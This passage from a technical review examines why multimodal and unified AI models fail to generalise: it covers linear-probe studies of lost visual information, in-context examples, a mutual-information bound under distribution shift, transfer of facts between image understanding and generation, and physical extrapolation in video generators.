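Zhang and colleagues considered whether the models misunderstood the question, extracted visual features that were too weak, or lacked a reliable mapping from features to answers. They concluded that the mapping was the main problem.

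To test for misunderstanding, the researchers added background to the prompts, including a description of each category. Average accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points for seven of ten models, but accuracy on individual tests sometimes rose or fell sharply. LLaVA gained 26 points on skin lesions and lost 18 on COVID CT scans, and GPT-4 fell to 6% or less on three molecular tests with two possible answers. Such low scores again suggest that the model gave unusable answers.

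The comparison for GPT-4 and Gemini also appears to mix two releases of each model. Their scores with the longer prompts match, to three decimal places, those in the study's earlier version, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which tested older releases, but the baseline scores are new.

In a second test of understanding, GPT-4o wrote questions about the prompts and graded the models' answers out of 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL scored at least 9 on average, while randomly shuffled answers scored 3 or less. Both models clearly understood the text, but a model can correctly repeat a description of a skin disease without being able to tell what it looks like.

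Zhang and colleagues tested the visual features by training a linear probe on the output of CLIP. A linear probe is a classifier that shows whether a simple rule can predict the answer from the features. It scored 84% on skin lesions and 97% on COVID X-rays, far above GPT-4 and Gemini, so the researchers ruled out weak features as the cause of those models' lower scores.

That conclusion is less certain than it appears. The probe learned from labelled examples of each task, while the language models had none, so the probe's advantage could come from the labels. GPT-4 and Gemini also don't use CLIP as their encoder. Zhang and colleagues report that the encoders of open models do about as well as CLIP, but the table they cite gives scores only for CLIP. Finally, the probe scored 100% on satellite pictures, where the best earlier result they list is 38%, so the probe was probably tested on an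 easier version of the task.

These tests make a faulty mapping plausible but do not isolate it. To isolate it, researchers would have to give probes the same labelled examples at several points inside one model and see where accuracy drops.

### Following the information through the model

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, did this with photographs and simple computer-generated scenes. They trained linear probes on the output of the encoder, the connector and the language model, then compared the probes' results with the written answers. They also trained control probes on shuffled labels to check that the original probes were using information in the features rather than learning the task themselves. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

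| Task | After the encoder | After the connector | After the language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting up to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

For breeds and species, nearly all the loss happens after the connector. Every probe was trained with the same labels, so labelled training cannot explain the drop. Chandhok and colleagues note that language models can classify breeds well from text alone, and they attribute the loss to the joint tuning of connector and language model. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 tuning examples (0.17%) concern dog breeds. Enlarging the language model in the newer LLaVA-NeXT from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised its written accuracy on breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, though the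 encoder probe's accuracy hardly changed.

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that these models' accuracy on a class was strongly correlated with how often that class appeared in training. With enough training data, they matched the best image classifiers. Udandarao and colleagues found the same dependence on frequency in CLIP, but in these models it arises even when the encoder already separates the classes.

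Linear probes can also miss information, because they find only what a simple rule can read. On spatial relations such as "left of", Chandhok and colleagues found that probes did poorly after both the encoder and the connector, though the model's written answers were better. They attribute the weak probe results to the encoder, but their probes averaged the features over the whole image, which removes much of the information about where things are. The probes may therefore have missed information that the language model could use.

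The language model also helps process the image. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much the image features in three CLIP-based models could draw on their context, and the language model largely compensated for the loss. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information useful for outlining objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. Because the language model can repair some weak features and lose some good ones, it is hard to fully separate the effects of a weak encoder from those of a faulty mapping.

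### Recognising the subject and still getting it wrong

A model can recognise what is in an image and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that located a photographed moth on the east coast of North America. When asked whether the moth was a pale tussock, a species native to Europe and Asia, the model correctly answered yes.

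A July 2026 study sorted such errors for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A model counted as recognising the subject if it accepted the right name and rejected three wrong ones. If a model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, the question was asked again with the subject's name included.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
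| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, answered correctly only once given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it, still wrong when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

No model correctly answered more than 20.8% of the questions about plants and animals, or more than 34.9% of the other questions. The scores are low partly because Vo and colleagues removed every question that any of the four models could answer without seeing the picture.

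The largest group of errors seems to call for better factual knowledge rather than better vision, but the recognition check is fairly easy. Its wrong names come at random from the same broad group, such as other mammals, so a model could pass with only a rough idea of the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their categories as practical labels rather than proven causes.

Models can also recognise a picture so readily that they overlook a change in it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested this with altered versions of classic visual illusions. In one well-known illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length. If someone edits the picture so that one line really is longer, a model that has memorised the illusion may still call them equal. Many models kept the same answer after such changes, much as image generators default to stock pictures.

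An image can also make a task harder than the same information in text. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models to plan routes on maps of up to 6 by 6 squares. On larger maps, where the start and goal were too far apart to fit within the trained size, most models scored nearly 0%, but those given the map as written coordinates averaged 83%. Models given images did worse than those given text even on familiar map sizes. As with the circle sizes in Sethi and colleagues' work, performance beyond the trained range depended heavily on how the condition was represented.

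### Examples in the prompt

If a model hasn't learned which label goes with a kind of image, a few labelled images in the prompt might supply the link. This technique, called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tried it with GPT-4 and Gemini, using examples from the same distribution as the test images.

| Test | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, eight examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, eight examples |
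|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID X-rays | 45.3% | 84.3% | 74.2% | 79.8% |
| COVID CT scans | 50.0% | 59.1% | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| Other chest X-rays | 63.4% | 73.6% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| Skin lesions | 54.4% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Tissue slides | 50.0% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 50.4% |

These tests are simplified and balanced, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Examples helped on four of the five, but on the molecular tests the changes were small and inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gains as further evidence of a faulty mapping. The gains fit that explanation, but examples also clarify what the categories mean and show the expected form of the answer, so they would also help a model that had misunderstood the question.

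When the examples came from a different domain within the same dataset, such as another style of picture, both models did only slightly worse than with matching examples and clearly better than with none.

Changing the proportions of the labels did more harm. The test stayed the same, but the eight examples went from four of each label to seven of one and one of the other. Gemini lost up to 13.1 percentage points and GPT-4 up to 9.7, although GPT-4 improved slightly on COVID X-rays when one of the labels dominated. A model that infers from the examples how common each label is will multiply the odds of the frequent label by seven, so it will choose that label even when an image favours the rare one by five to one.

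Misleading cues in the prompt had mixed effects. For example, every cat in the prompt might be a sketch and every dog a photograph, while the test contains photographed cats and sketched dogs. GPT-4's accuracy on coloured digits fell from 89.6% with no examples to 49.0% with two misleading ones, but was 80.3% with eight. On pictures of objects in several styles, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 73.0% with two examples but rose to 97.0% with eight. Gemini's accuracy on the same pictures fell by 8 points with eight examples. Because the baseline had no examples, these results don't show how much of each change came from the misleading cue and how much from adding examples.

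Accuracy also depends on which examples the model is given. In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini one labelled image from a different hospital or data source. The table shows Gemini's accuracy for three ways of choosing that image.

| Example | Tissue slides | Skin lesions | COVID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 32.6% | 52.8% |
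| Random | 53.9% | 25.7% | 44.5% |
| Most similar, according to a general encoder | 59.9% | 28.7% | 51.7% |
| Most similar, according to an encoder tuned on the task | 62.8% | 40.9% | 54.2% |

The tuned encoder had learned from labelled images to group each class together across hospitals. The label of the example it selects is therefore already a guess at the answer, and Gemini could do fairly well just by copying it. On tissue slides, the method gained 34.2 points with up to seven examples, compared with using none. A classifier tuned on the same kind of data gained 32.4 points by itself, so Gemini may have contributed little.

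Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 different examples with each of 77 tissue slides, and the model answered correctly for 73 of the slides with at least one example. They took this as a sign of how much choosing better examples could help. But there were only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 attempts.

### A limit on the information lost

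Accuracy on two datasets is hard to compare if one is simply more difficult. Oh and colleagues propose a measure that corrects for this, based on mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = E[log p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here X is the query, made up of an image and a text, and Y is the correct response. If Ŷ is the model's response, the effective mutual information is

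EMI = I(X; Ŷ) − I(X; Y)

Suppose a set of everyday images has four equally common answers, and each image determines its answer. The correct answers then carry 2 bits of information about the images. In a medical set with two equally common answers, they carry 1 bit. A perfect model has an EMI of zero on both sets, even though its plain mutual information falls from 2 bits to 1. A model that is perfect on the everyday images but ignores the medical ones has an EMI of −1 on the medical set, 1 bit lower than on the everyday set.

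Mutual information measures how much a model's responses depend on the query, not whether they are correct. If tumours and healthy tissue are equally common, a model that always mistakes each for the other still conveys 1 bit, as much as the correct answers would. Its effective mutual information (EMI) is therefore zero, the same as a perfect model's. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI stays close to a measure of answer preference, but only for a model whose responses already approximate the correct ones, so EMI could miss a model that is consistently wrong.

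Their main result limits how much EMI can fall between the tuning distribution P and a shifted distribution Q:

EMI(P) − EMI(Q) ≤ H [√D(P_image, Q_image) + √D(P_text, Q_text)] + 8 (δ_P + δ_Q)^(1/4)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. The two square roots measure how far the images and the texts have shifted. H is the combined uncertainty of the correct response and the model's response, taken at the query where it is largest, so open-ended questions allow a larger loss. Each δ bounds how far the model's overall mix of responses differs from the correct mix. A model that answers "healthy" 90% of the time when half the slides show tumours has a large δ.

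This version assumes that the shift changes neither the correct response to each query nor how images and texts go together. A more general version adds terms for both kinds of change, so it would cover the earlier example of "football" in Britain and America.

The bound can be very loose. If the two δ values add up to just 0.01, the last term is about 2.5, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. The bound is more useful for comparing the likely severity of shifts than for predicting the actual loss.

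Oh and colleagues tested four LLaVA models on unfamiliar images and questions. They blurred images or covered them with artificial frost, added typing errors or replaced words in the questions, and combined these changes into 34 shifts. Another 27 came from more unusual photographs and from translating the questions into six languages. More severe shifts lowered performance further, and shifting image and text together lowered it more than shifting either alone.

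| Relationship | Artificial shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| EMI and win rate, rank correlation | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Loss of EMI and its bound, correlation over all models | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as a judge, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. On the natural shifts, a correlation of 0.57 means the bound accounts for about a third of the variation in measured loss. The 61 shifts reuse the same altered images and questions in different combinations, so they provide less evidence than 61 independent shifts would. None involved medical or molecular images, and Oh and colleagues leave the study of misleading cues to future work.

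### Thermal, depth and other unfamiliar sensors

A thermal camera records heat, and a depth sensor records distance. Software usually displays these measurements as colours, so a person can recognise a car in the picture without knowing what the colours mean. In *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal language models both to recognise objects in such pictures and to interpret the colours, using no images from the sensors they wanted to test.

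Researchers made invented sensor images from ordinary photographs by removing the colour, changing the distribution of light and dark, applying one of 22 colour scales, and adding noise or blur. They also invented a physical meaning for the colours and explained it in the prompt. The models trained on about 50,000 examples, including 12,000 ordinary ones. Some questions asked what was in the scene or what colours it had, and others could only be answered using the explanation in the prompt.

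The benchmark has the same division between perception questions, which can be answered without knowing the sensor, and understanding questions, which come with an explanation of it. The table shows average gains, in percentage points, for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how much the explanation alone helped the untrained models on the understanding questions.

| Images | Training, perception | Training, understanding | Explanation, no training |
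|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 6.6 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| Depth | 7.0 | 3.8 | 35.4 |
| X-ray | 6.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Optical flow, which displays motion as colour | 14.2 | 5.8 | not reported |
| Photographs in an artificial style | 7.5 | 2.7 | not reported |
| Photographs recoloured by the training method | 7.7 | 2.8 | not reported |
| Average | 8.2 | 3.8 | |

For depth images, a written explanation helped far more than training. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8% without an explanation of the colours and 87.2% with one in the prompt. Training then raised the score to 91.5%. The explanation changed neither the images nor the model's weights, which is good evidence that the model could already distinguish the relevant colours and lacked only their meaning. Written background helped much less in the medical tests of Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that a tumour's appearance is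 much harder to describe than a colour scale for distance, which a sentence can fully explain.

Nobody outside the developers can check what the original models trained on, so some "unseen" images may not have been new to them. Yuan and colleagues accept that thermal and X-ray images have inevitably entered the training data of recent models, which would account for how little an explanation of X-rays added. The recoloured photographs also come from the same process as the training images, with different settings.

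Training on both kinds of question improved perception more than training on either kind alone. Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters scored 78.1% on perception before training, 78.0% after training only on understanding questions, 81.7% after training only on perception questions, and 84.1% after training on both. Practice with the question format cannot explain the whole gain, because the understanding questions gave similar practice without improving perception on their own. The experiment does not include a model trained on the same scenes in their original colours, so it does not show how much the invented sensors themselves contributed.

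## Concepts learned in one direction and tested in the other

A unified model both writes about images and generates them, so it can learn a concept through one task and then need it for the other. Suppose many training pictures show the number 10 on the jersey of a fictional player called Arvenbrock, but the prompts never mention the number. A model trained to generate these pictures may draw the jersey correctly but fail to answer a written question about the number. In the reverse case, a model reads that a character's favourite fruit is the strawberry, and a user then asks for a picture of the character's favourite fruit.

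Each request combines a concept with a task, and both combinations are missing from the training data. Researchers call the writing task "understanding" and the drawing task "generation". As with any request outside the support of the training data, training on the jersey pictures does not penalise a wrong written answer.

### What shared weights could carry across

Many unified models use one language model to generate both images and text. If the same internal state represents "triangle" whether the model is processing the word, processing a picture of a triangle or generating one, then linking a new name to that state for image generation also links it for text generation. But training doesn't force the network to use a single state. It could learn to map the name directly to image codes without involving the word "triangle".

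Separate encoders and decoders make such a route more likely. Janus-Pro, a unified model from 2025, reads images through an encoder trained to match pictures with text, but generates them using codes from a different network that compresses and reconstructs images. The language model therefore receives a triangle in a different form from the one it outputs. BAGEL and Qwen-Image share even less between understanding and generation. BAGEL has separate weights for the two tasks, connected through attention, and Qwen-Image passes the language model's final state to a separate diffusion model.

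Discussions of unified models often conflate three claims: that both tasks use the same weights, that training on one task raises scores on the other, and that a specific new fact learned through one task is available in the other. None of these claims implies the others. Training a model to draw might improve its handling of position in general, and so raise its test scores, without enabling it to state the number on a particular jersey it has learned to draw.

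### Does practice at drawing improve answers?

*Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares mixed training with training on a single task. One dataset contains drawn smartwatch faces, each showing a time, a weather icon and a battery level. The other contains celebrity photographs labelled with seven attributes, such as hats and glasses. By default, each dataset provided 60,000 questions about images, 60,000 captions and 60,000 prompts for generating images.

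The experiment used two kinds of image representation with the same 7-billion-parameter language model. SigLIP vectors come from an encoder trained to match images with text, and VQ-VAE codes come from a network trained to reconstruct images. Using either one for input and either one for output gave four models. Most of them did better with mixed training than with a single task, and the gains tended to be larger when input and output used the same representation.

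To test whether the match between the two representations mattered, Zhang and colleagues applied a fixed, reversible distortion to the image vectors entering the language model. The distortion lost no information and changed the accuracy of models trained only on understanding by at most 1.6 percentage points. Models with mixed training got worse, and some fell below their single-task counterparts. This is good evidence that gains across tasks depend on how the two representations relate.

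Adding examples of one task often helped the other at first, but the benefit could level off or reverse as the data became unbalanced. The evidence for better generation is weaker than the evidence for better answers, because the researchers scored images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which does not measure whether a watch shows the requested time.

They came closer to testing a single concept by making weather rare in the understanding data. They removed it from the captions and gave it only a 5% chance of appearing in a question, but left the generation data unchanged. Models trained only on understanding struggled to identify the weather, while those trained on both understanding and generation did much better. The same change to battery level gave a similar but weaker result, especially for models that read images as VQ-VAE codes.

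A linear probe identified the weather from the input vectors with 100% accuracy, even in the models trained only on understanding. Those models had the visual information but had not learned to use it, much as LLaVA lost information about dog breeds after the connector. Recovery still occurred with separate input and output connectors, so the shared language model probably carried the link between icon and word. However, every test question included a picture of the icon, and a small share of the training questions still concerned weather, so the model did not have to recall an entirely new fact.

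Zhang and colleagues also added 350,000 image-generation examples to the training of LLaVA-1.5. One version learned to generate CLIP vectors and improved on six of eight understanding benchmarks. The other learned to generate VQ-VAE codes and improved on seven, though one of those gains was only 0.1 points. LLaVA encodes its input images with CLIP, so the VQ-VAE version, whose input and output representations differ, did at least as well as the CLIP version, whose representations match. This is contrary to the pattern in the smaller experiments. Both versions also trained on more images and captions, and without a model trained to describe those same images, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from learning to generate them.

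*UnifiedVisual* (2025) reports a similar gain. With understanding data fixed at 120,000 examples, adding generation data steadily raised scores on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in an image. Both experiments support a link between scores on the two tasks, but they don't show that a model learned a particular fact from one task and used it in the other.

### Unified models against their base models

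Results from released models are less encouraging. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared unified models with the vision-language models they were built from, or the closest available substitute. Its 3,000 questions cover areas such as geometry, charts, puzzles and spatial relations. When the unified models answered without generating images, 13 of 17 scored below their comparison model. OmniGen2, for instance, scored 32.0% against 34.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, and MammothModa2 scored 30.0% against 37.8% for Qwen3-VL.

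BAGEL, Janus-Pro, AIA and MMaDA scored 1.5 to 4.0 points higher. These comparisons are less exact. BAGEL, for example, was built from a text-only language model, but Wen and colleagues compared it with the unrelated LLaVA-OneVision. Some of the losses may have little to do with understanding. MammothModa2 scored 0% on geometry while its base model scored 39%, which suggests a problem with the form of its answers.

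Asking a model to draw an intermediate picture before answering usually lowered its score, but it sometimes helped on spatial tasks and visual illusions. BAGEL's accuracy on mazes rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, though Ovis-U1's accuracy on the same mazes fell from 13.4% to 0.3%.

Wen and colleagues attribute the general decline to interference between the two training objectives. That is plausible, but developers change the data and much else when they turn a base model into a unified one, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Zhang and colleagues made a different comparison, in which single-task and mixed models started from the same language model and learned a few attributes that appeared in both tasks. A finished vision-language model, by contrast, has already had extensive training in understanding, so training it to generate images can improve that understanding less and disrupt it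 more.

### Facts taught in words and requested as pictures

The November 2025 study *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* tested whether specific facts learned as text transfer to image generation. It trained the language part of each model on written profiles of invented characters, such as "Kaelorix, a blond boy whose favourite fruit is the strawberry". After checking in text that the models had learned the facts, it asked them for pictures. Some prompts gave a name and asked for a portrait of the character or a picture of their favourite fruit or flower. Others listed attributes and asked for the matching character.

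| Model | Picture from a name | Character from attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| BAGEL | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| Blip3o | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| BAGEL, reasoning in text first | 63% | 15% | 44% |

Without written reasoning, few of the facts appeared in the generated images. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before generating an image, it could state that Kaelorix likes strawberries and then generate a strawberry from an ordinary prompt. The improvement therefore shows that the language part had learned the fact and could state it, but not that the image generator had learned it.

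Reasoning helped BAGEL much less when it had to identify a character from a list of attributes. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. If BAGEL cannot get from the attributes to the name in text, its reasoning gives the generator nothing useful.

The same study tested reasoning that required no new facts. Some prompts asked for as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2, and others gave rules such as "A means 1, and 1 means a cat" and asked for the animal that A stands for. BAGEL's average score rose from 2.8% to 50.8% when it wrote out the steps. The scores of zero on the rule task make the baseline look worse than it was, because a model got credit only if it correctly answered both of two prompts that had different answers. A model that always drew a cat would therefore score zero despite being right half the time.

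The researchers then generated pictures using written reasoning, kept those that the model itself judged correct, and trained BAGEL to produce them without the written steps. After training on single-step arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 7% to 29% on single-step problems and from 4% to 16% on three-step ones. Training directly on longer chains of rules failed because the model learned to draw the same one of the two possible objects every time. Starting with short chains and moving on to longer ones raised accuracy on three-step chains from zero to 27%. The model can thus learn to do some reasoning without writing it out, though it still failed on most of the harder problems.

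Blip3o's higher score may come from the way it passes information to its image generator. It uses a series of learned queries, which are vectors that collect information from the language model. When the researchers decoded these vectors into words, the character's attributes were prominent in the middle of the series and the requested fruit was prominent towards the end. This resembles a short chain of reasoning, but the study includes only one model of this design, and it failed on most requests.

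### Facts taught in pictures and requested in words

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) tested the opposite direction. The researchers fine-tuned Janus-Pro and Harmon, a smaller unified model, to draw 600 invented people from their names. They changed only the language model's weights, so anything new had to be stored in the same component that writes the answers. The models drew the right eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories with high accuracy. They answered multiple-choice questions about the same features correctly about a third as often, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

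Aerni and colleagues found the same failure with memorised portraits and with made-up words for shapes, positions, colours and background patterns. The models could draw combinations of these words that were missing from training, so they had learned the words as separate factors. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked which position a word meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Shared weights are therefore not enough for a fact to transfer, even when the model can combine the concept with others in new ways.

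*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) uses 350 invented facts in seven categories, such as the shape of a badge, the number on a jersey and the title of a book. Each fact appeared in about 25 training pictures but in none of the prompts. Fine-tuning only on pictures could damage a model's ability to answer questions, and the study reduces this problem by mixing in 10,000 unrelated written questions.

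After this training alone, the models answered 8.9% to 20.0% of written questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for guessing. Only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing overall. Its clearest result was on questions about which of two countries is larger on a map, where it scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The chance of guessing that well on 50 questions is less than 1%, but the study includes a dozen results of this kind, so this one is only modest evidence of transfer.

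Li and colleagues then trained the models further on half of the fictional entities and tested them on the other half, whose facts still appeared only in pictures. One kind of further training used written questions and answers. The other added answers in which the model generates a picture, describes it and then gives the fact. The table shows overall accuracy, and its last column gives results after both kinds of training, when the model draws a picture before answering.

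| Model | Correct in pictures, no extra training | Correct in text, no extra training | Written answers added | Answers with pictures also added | Draws before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

Some individual results were higher than these averages. With written answers added, SenseNova-U1 got all 25 of the untaught map questions right and 68% of the badge shapes, compared with 20% for guessing. After training on answers with pictures, GLM-Omni reached 64% on badge shapes and 40% on the arrangement of stripes on flags. Luck cannot explain these scores, so the models did transfer some specific facts from generated pictures to written answers. But every model scored 0% on jersey numbers and book titles, even though SenseNova-U1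 had drawn 88% of the jersey numbers correctly before the extra training.

Learning to generate the images in those longer answers seems to have helped GLM-Omni. When Li and colleagues kept the same sequences but removed the training loss on the images, its accuracy fell from 26.9% to 13.7%. Letting the model draw before it answers also raised its accuracy on jersey numbers from 0% to 36%. Drawing first lets the model read the answer from a picture, which is a more familiar task than recalling it, just as BAGEL's written reasoning let it work from an ordinary prompt instead of recall.

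The model was usually more likely to state a fact correctly in text if it could draw it. After training on answers with pictures, SenseNova-U1 gave correct text answers for 44% of the facts it drew correctly and 8% of those it did not. Part of this difference may come from combining the seven categories, since a category that is easy in both text and pictures would produce such a pattern even if individual facts did not transfer.

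### The gap in released models

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 646 questions that a model can answer either in text or with an image. On questions about world knowledge, BAGEL was right 88.2% of the time in text and 58.5% in images. It was right in both forms on 52.2% of the questions, close to the 51.6% expected if success in one form were independent of success in the other. GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI system, had the smallest overall gap of the models tested, but it also did much better in text (95.9%) than in images (68.0%).

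A model can have the right answer and still produce a wrong image because it draws poorly. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in a similar test. Models answered 2,164 questions in text and as pictures of the written answer. In the control, they received the correct answer and only had to draw the words. Performance collapsed when the models had to work out the answer and draw it, but the drop had almost no correlation with how well they drew supplied words, so poor lettering alone is unlikely to explain it.

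A model can also reproduce an image more accurately than it describes it. Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine well-known film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, while the descriptions failed about 45%, often by inventing characters or objects. The training data for ChatGPT-5 is not public, but websites probably show posters far more often than they describe them in detail.

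Wang and colleagues also changed what three models had learned, for example by teaching them to treat a microwave as a rice cooker. Training on either understanding or generation left the other nearly unchanged. Teaching the models new facts had a small effect on the other task. These results are less precise than those of Li and colleagues because they cover only about 100 facts, but they also suggest that a model can store a fact for one task without making it available to the other.

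### Why the results on transfer differ

The models of Zhang and colleagues recovered a rare attribute, but they only had to name a weather icon they were shown. The models of Aerni and colleagues had to recall the faces of invented people without a picture, and they described these new faces little better than chance.

The studies also differ in training. Zhang and colleagues trained on both tasks together and used the same words for the same attributes in questions and drawing prompts, while Aerni and colleagues trained only on drawing. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters, because written answers generally improved once the models had practised both tasks on some of the entities.

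Architecture may explain part of the remaining variation. SenseNova-U1, which processes pixels without separate pretrained image encoders, transferred the most facts in its study before any extra training. BAGEL, which uses separate weights for the two tasks, transferred the fewest, but it had drawn only 31.4% of the facts correctly and so had fewer to transfer. Zhang and colleagues varied the image representations while keeping the language model fixed, but they tested a rare attribute. Repeating that comparison with entirely new facts would show whether matched representations also help a model recall what it has learned to draw.

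## Motion and physical law in generated video

A ball dropped from rest falls ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the strength of gravity. The formula is the same on the Moon as on Earth, so we can calculate the correct fall for a gravity that no training video showed and compare it with a generated one. This makes physics an unusually clean test of extrapolation. The comparison also exposes errors that a viewer would miss, since a ball can follow a natural-looking path at the wrong rate.

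### Two predictions for unusual gravity

A video generator that has not learned the law might fall back on one global default, such as Earth's gravity, whatever the prompt requests. Alternatively, it might copy the nearest trained case. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PHYSWEEP*, turn both ideas into formulas that an experiment can test. If θ is the requested value, θ̂ the value in the generated video and θ₀ the default, then

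global default: θ̂ = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

nearest case: θ̂ = the trained value closest to θ

α is the weight of the request. At α = 1 the model's output matches the request exactly, and at α = 0 the request has no effect.

Suppose the training videos show gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², most often 9.8. The table gives the distance a ball would fall in one second.

| Requested gravity | Correct | Global default, α = 0 | Global default, α = 0.5 | Nearest trained case |
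|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s² (the Moon) | 0.8 m | 4.9 m | 2.9 m | 2.5 m |
| 12 m/s² | 6.0 m | 4.9 m | 5.5 m | 6.0 m |
| 25 m/s² (about Jupiter's) | 12.5 m | 4.9 m | 8.7 m | 7.5 m |

A single request may not be enough to tell the explanations apart. On the Moon, a partial return to the default produces much the same result as copying the nearest case. The request for 12 m/s² helps distinguish them, because a model that copies the nearest case gets it right and a model with a strong default does not.

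### Learning motion from a simulator

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger models and more data would enable a video generator to learn physical laws on its own. Kang posted the first version in November 2024, after OpenAI presented its video model Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world.

The researchers trained diffusion transformers on simulated videos of plain two-dimensional shapes. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball following a parabola. Each model received the first three frames, which show how fast everything is moving, and generated the rest.

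The study's project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, reports velocity errors for the ball at constant speed. Within the trained range, the error was 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos and 0.012 for a large model trained on 3 million. The same measurement gives 0.010 on the simulator's own videos, so the large model was nearly perfect. Outside that range, scaling up the model and data brought no comparable improvement, and a still larger model trained on the 3 million videos did no better.

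The models handled gaps inside the training range better, up to a point. When the training speeds ran from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, balls at the speeds in between drifted away from the speed in their first frames. With a narrower gap, the models mostly got the missing speeds right. In collisions, where both balls' speeds vary, the models were almost as accurate in large holes in the middle of the trained region as on trained values, but they made large errors beyond its edges. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models interpolate well even from very sparse data, though the failure across the wide speed gap is an exception.

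New combinations of objects gave more encouraging results. In the PHYRE simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and collided. Kang and colleagues call each of the 70 possible selections a template. They kept ten templates for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos looked physically abnormal.

| Templates in training | Abnormal videos, trained templates | Abnormal videos, new templates |
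|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 templates produced abnormal videos 24% of the time on new ones. These results agree with the still-image experiments in which coverage improved compositional generalization. But the number of different training videos appears to have grown with the number of templates, so the table, unlike the fixed-budget experiment of Sethi and colleagues, does not separate the two effects.

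The models could also combine events that appeared only separately in training. After training on videos of either a moving square or a ball bouncing off a wall, a model could generate both events at once. Each event occupied its own part of the frame, and Bradley's local scores would predict success in that situation.

### What counts as the nearest case

Kang and colleagues attribute the failures outside the trained range to models copying the closest training example. In one experiment, they trained models on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them at speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. A model that had seen only balls moving right sped the slow balls up, as expected if it was copying the closest example. A model that had seen balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball turn around and move left.

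This reversal does not fit the simple form of the rule. For a ball moving right at 1.0, the slowest trained ball moving right differs in velocity by 1.5, while the slowest one moving left differs by 3.5. If the model was copying a leftward example, it must have matched the videos by something other than velocity, perhaps visual similarity. A slow ball barely moves in three frames, so the pixels look much the same whether it is moving left or right.

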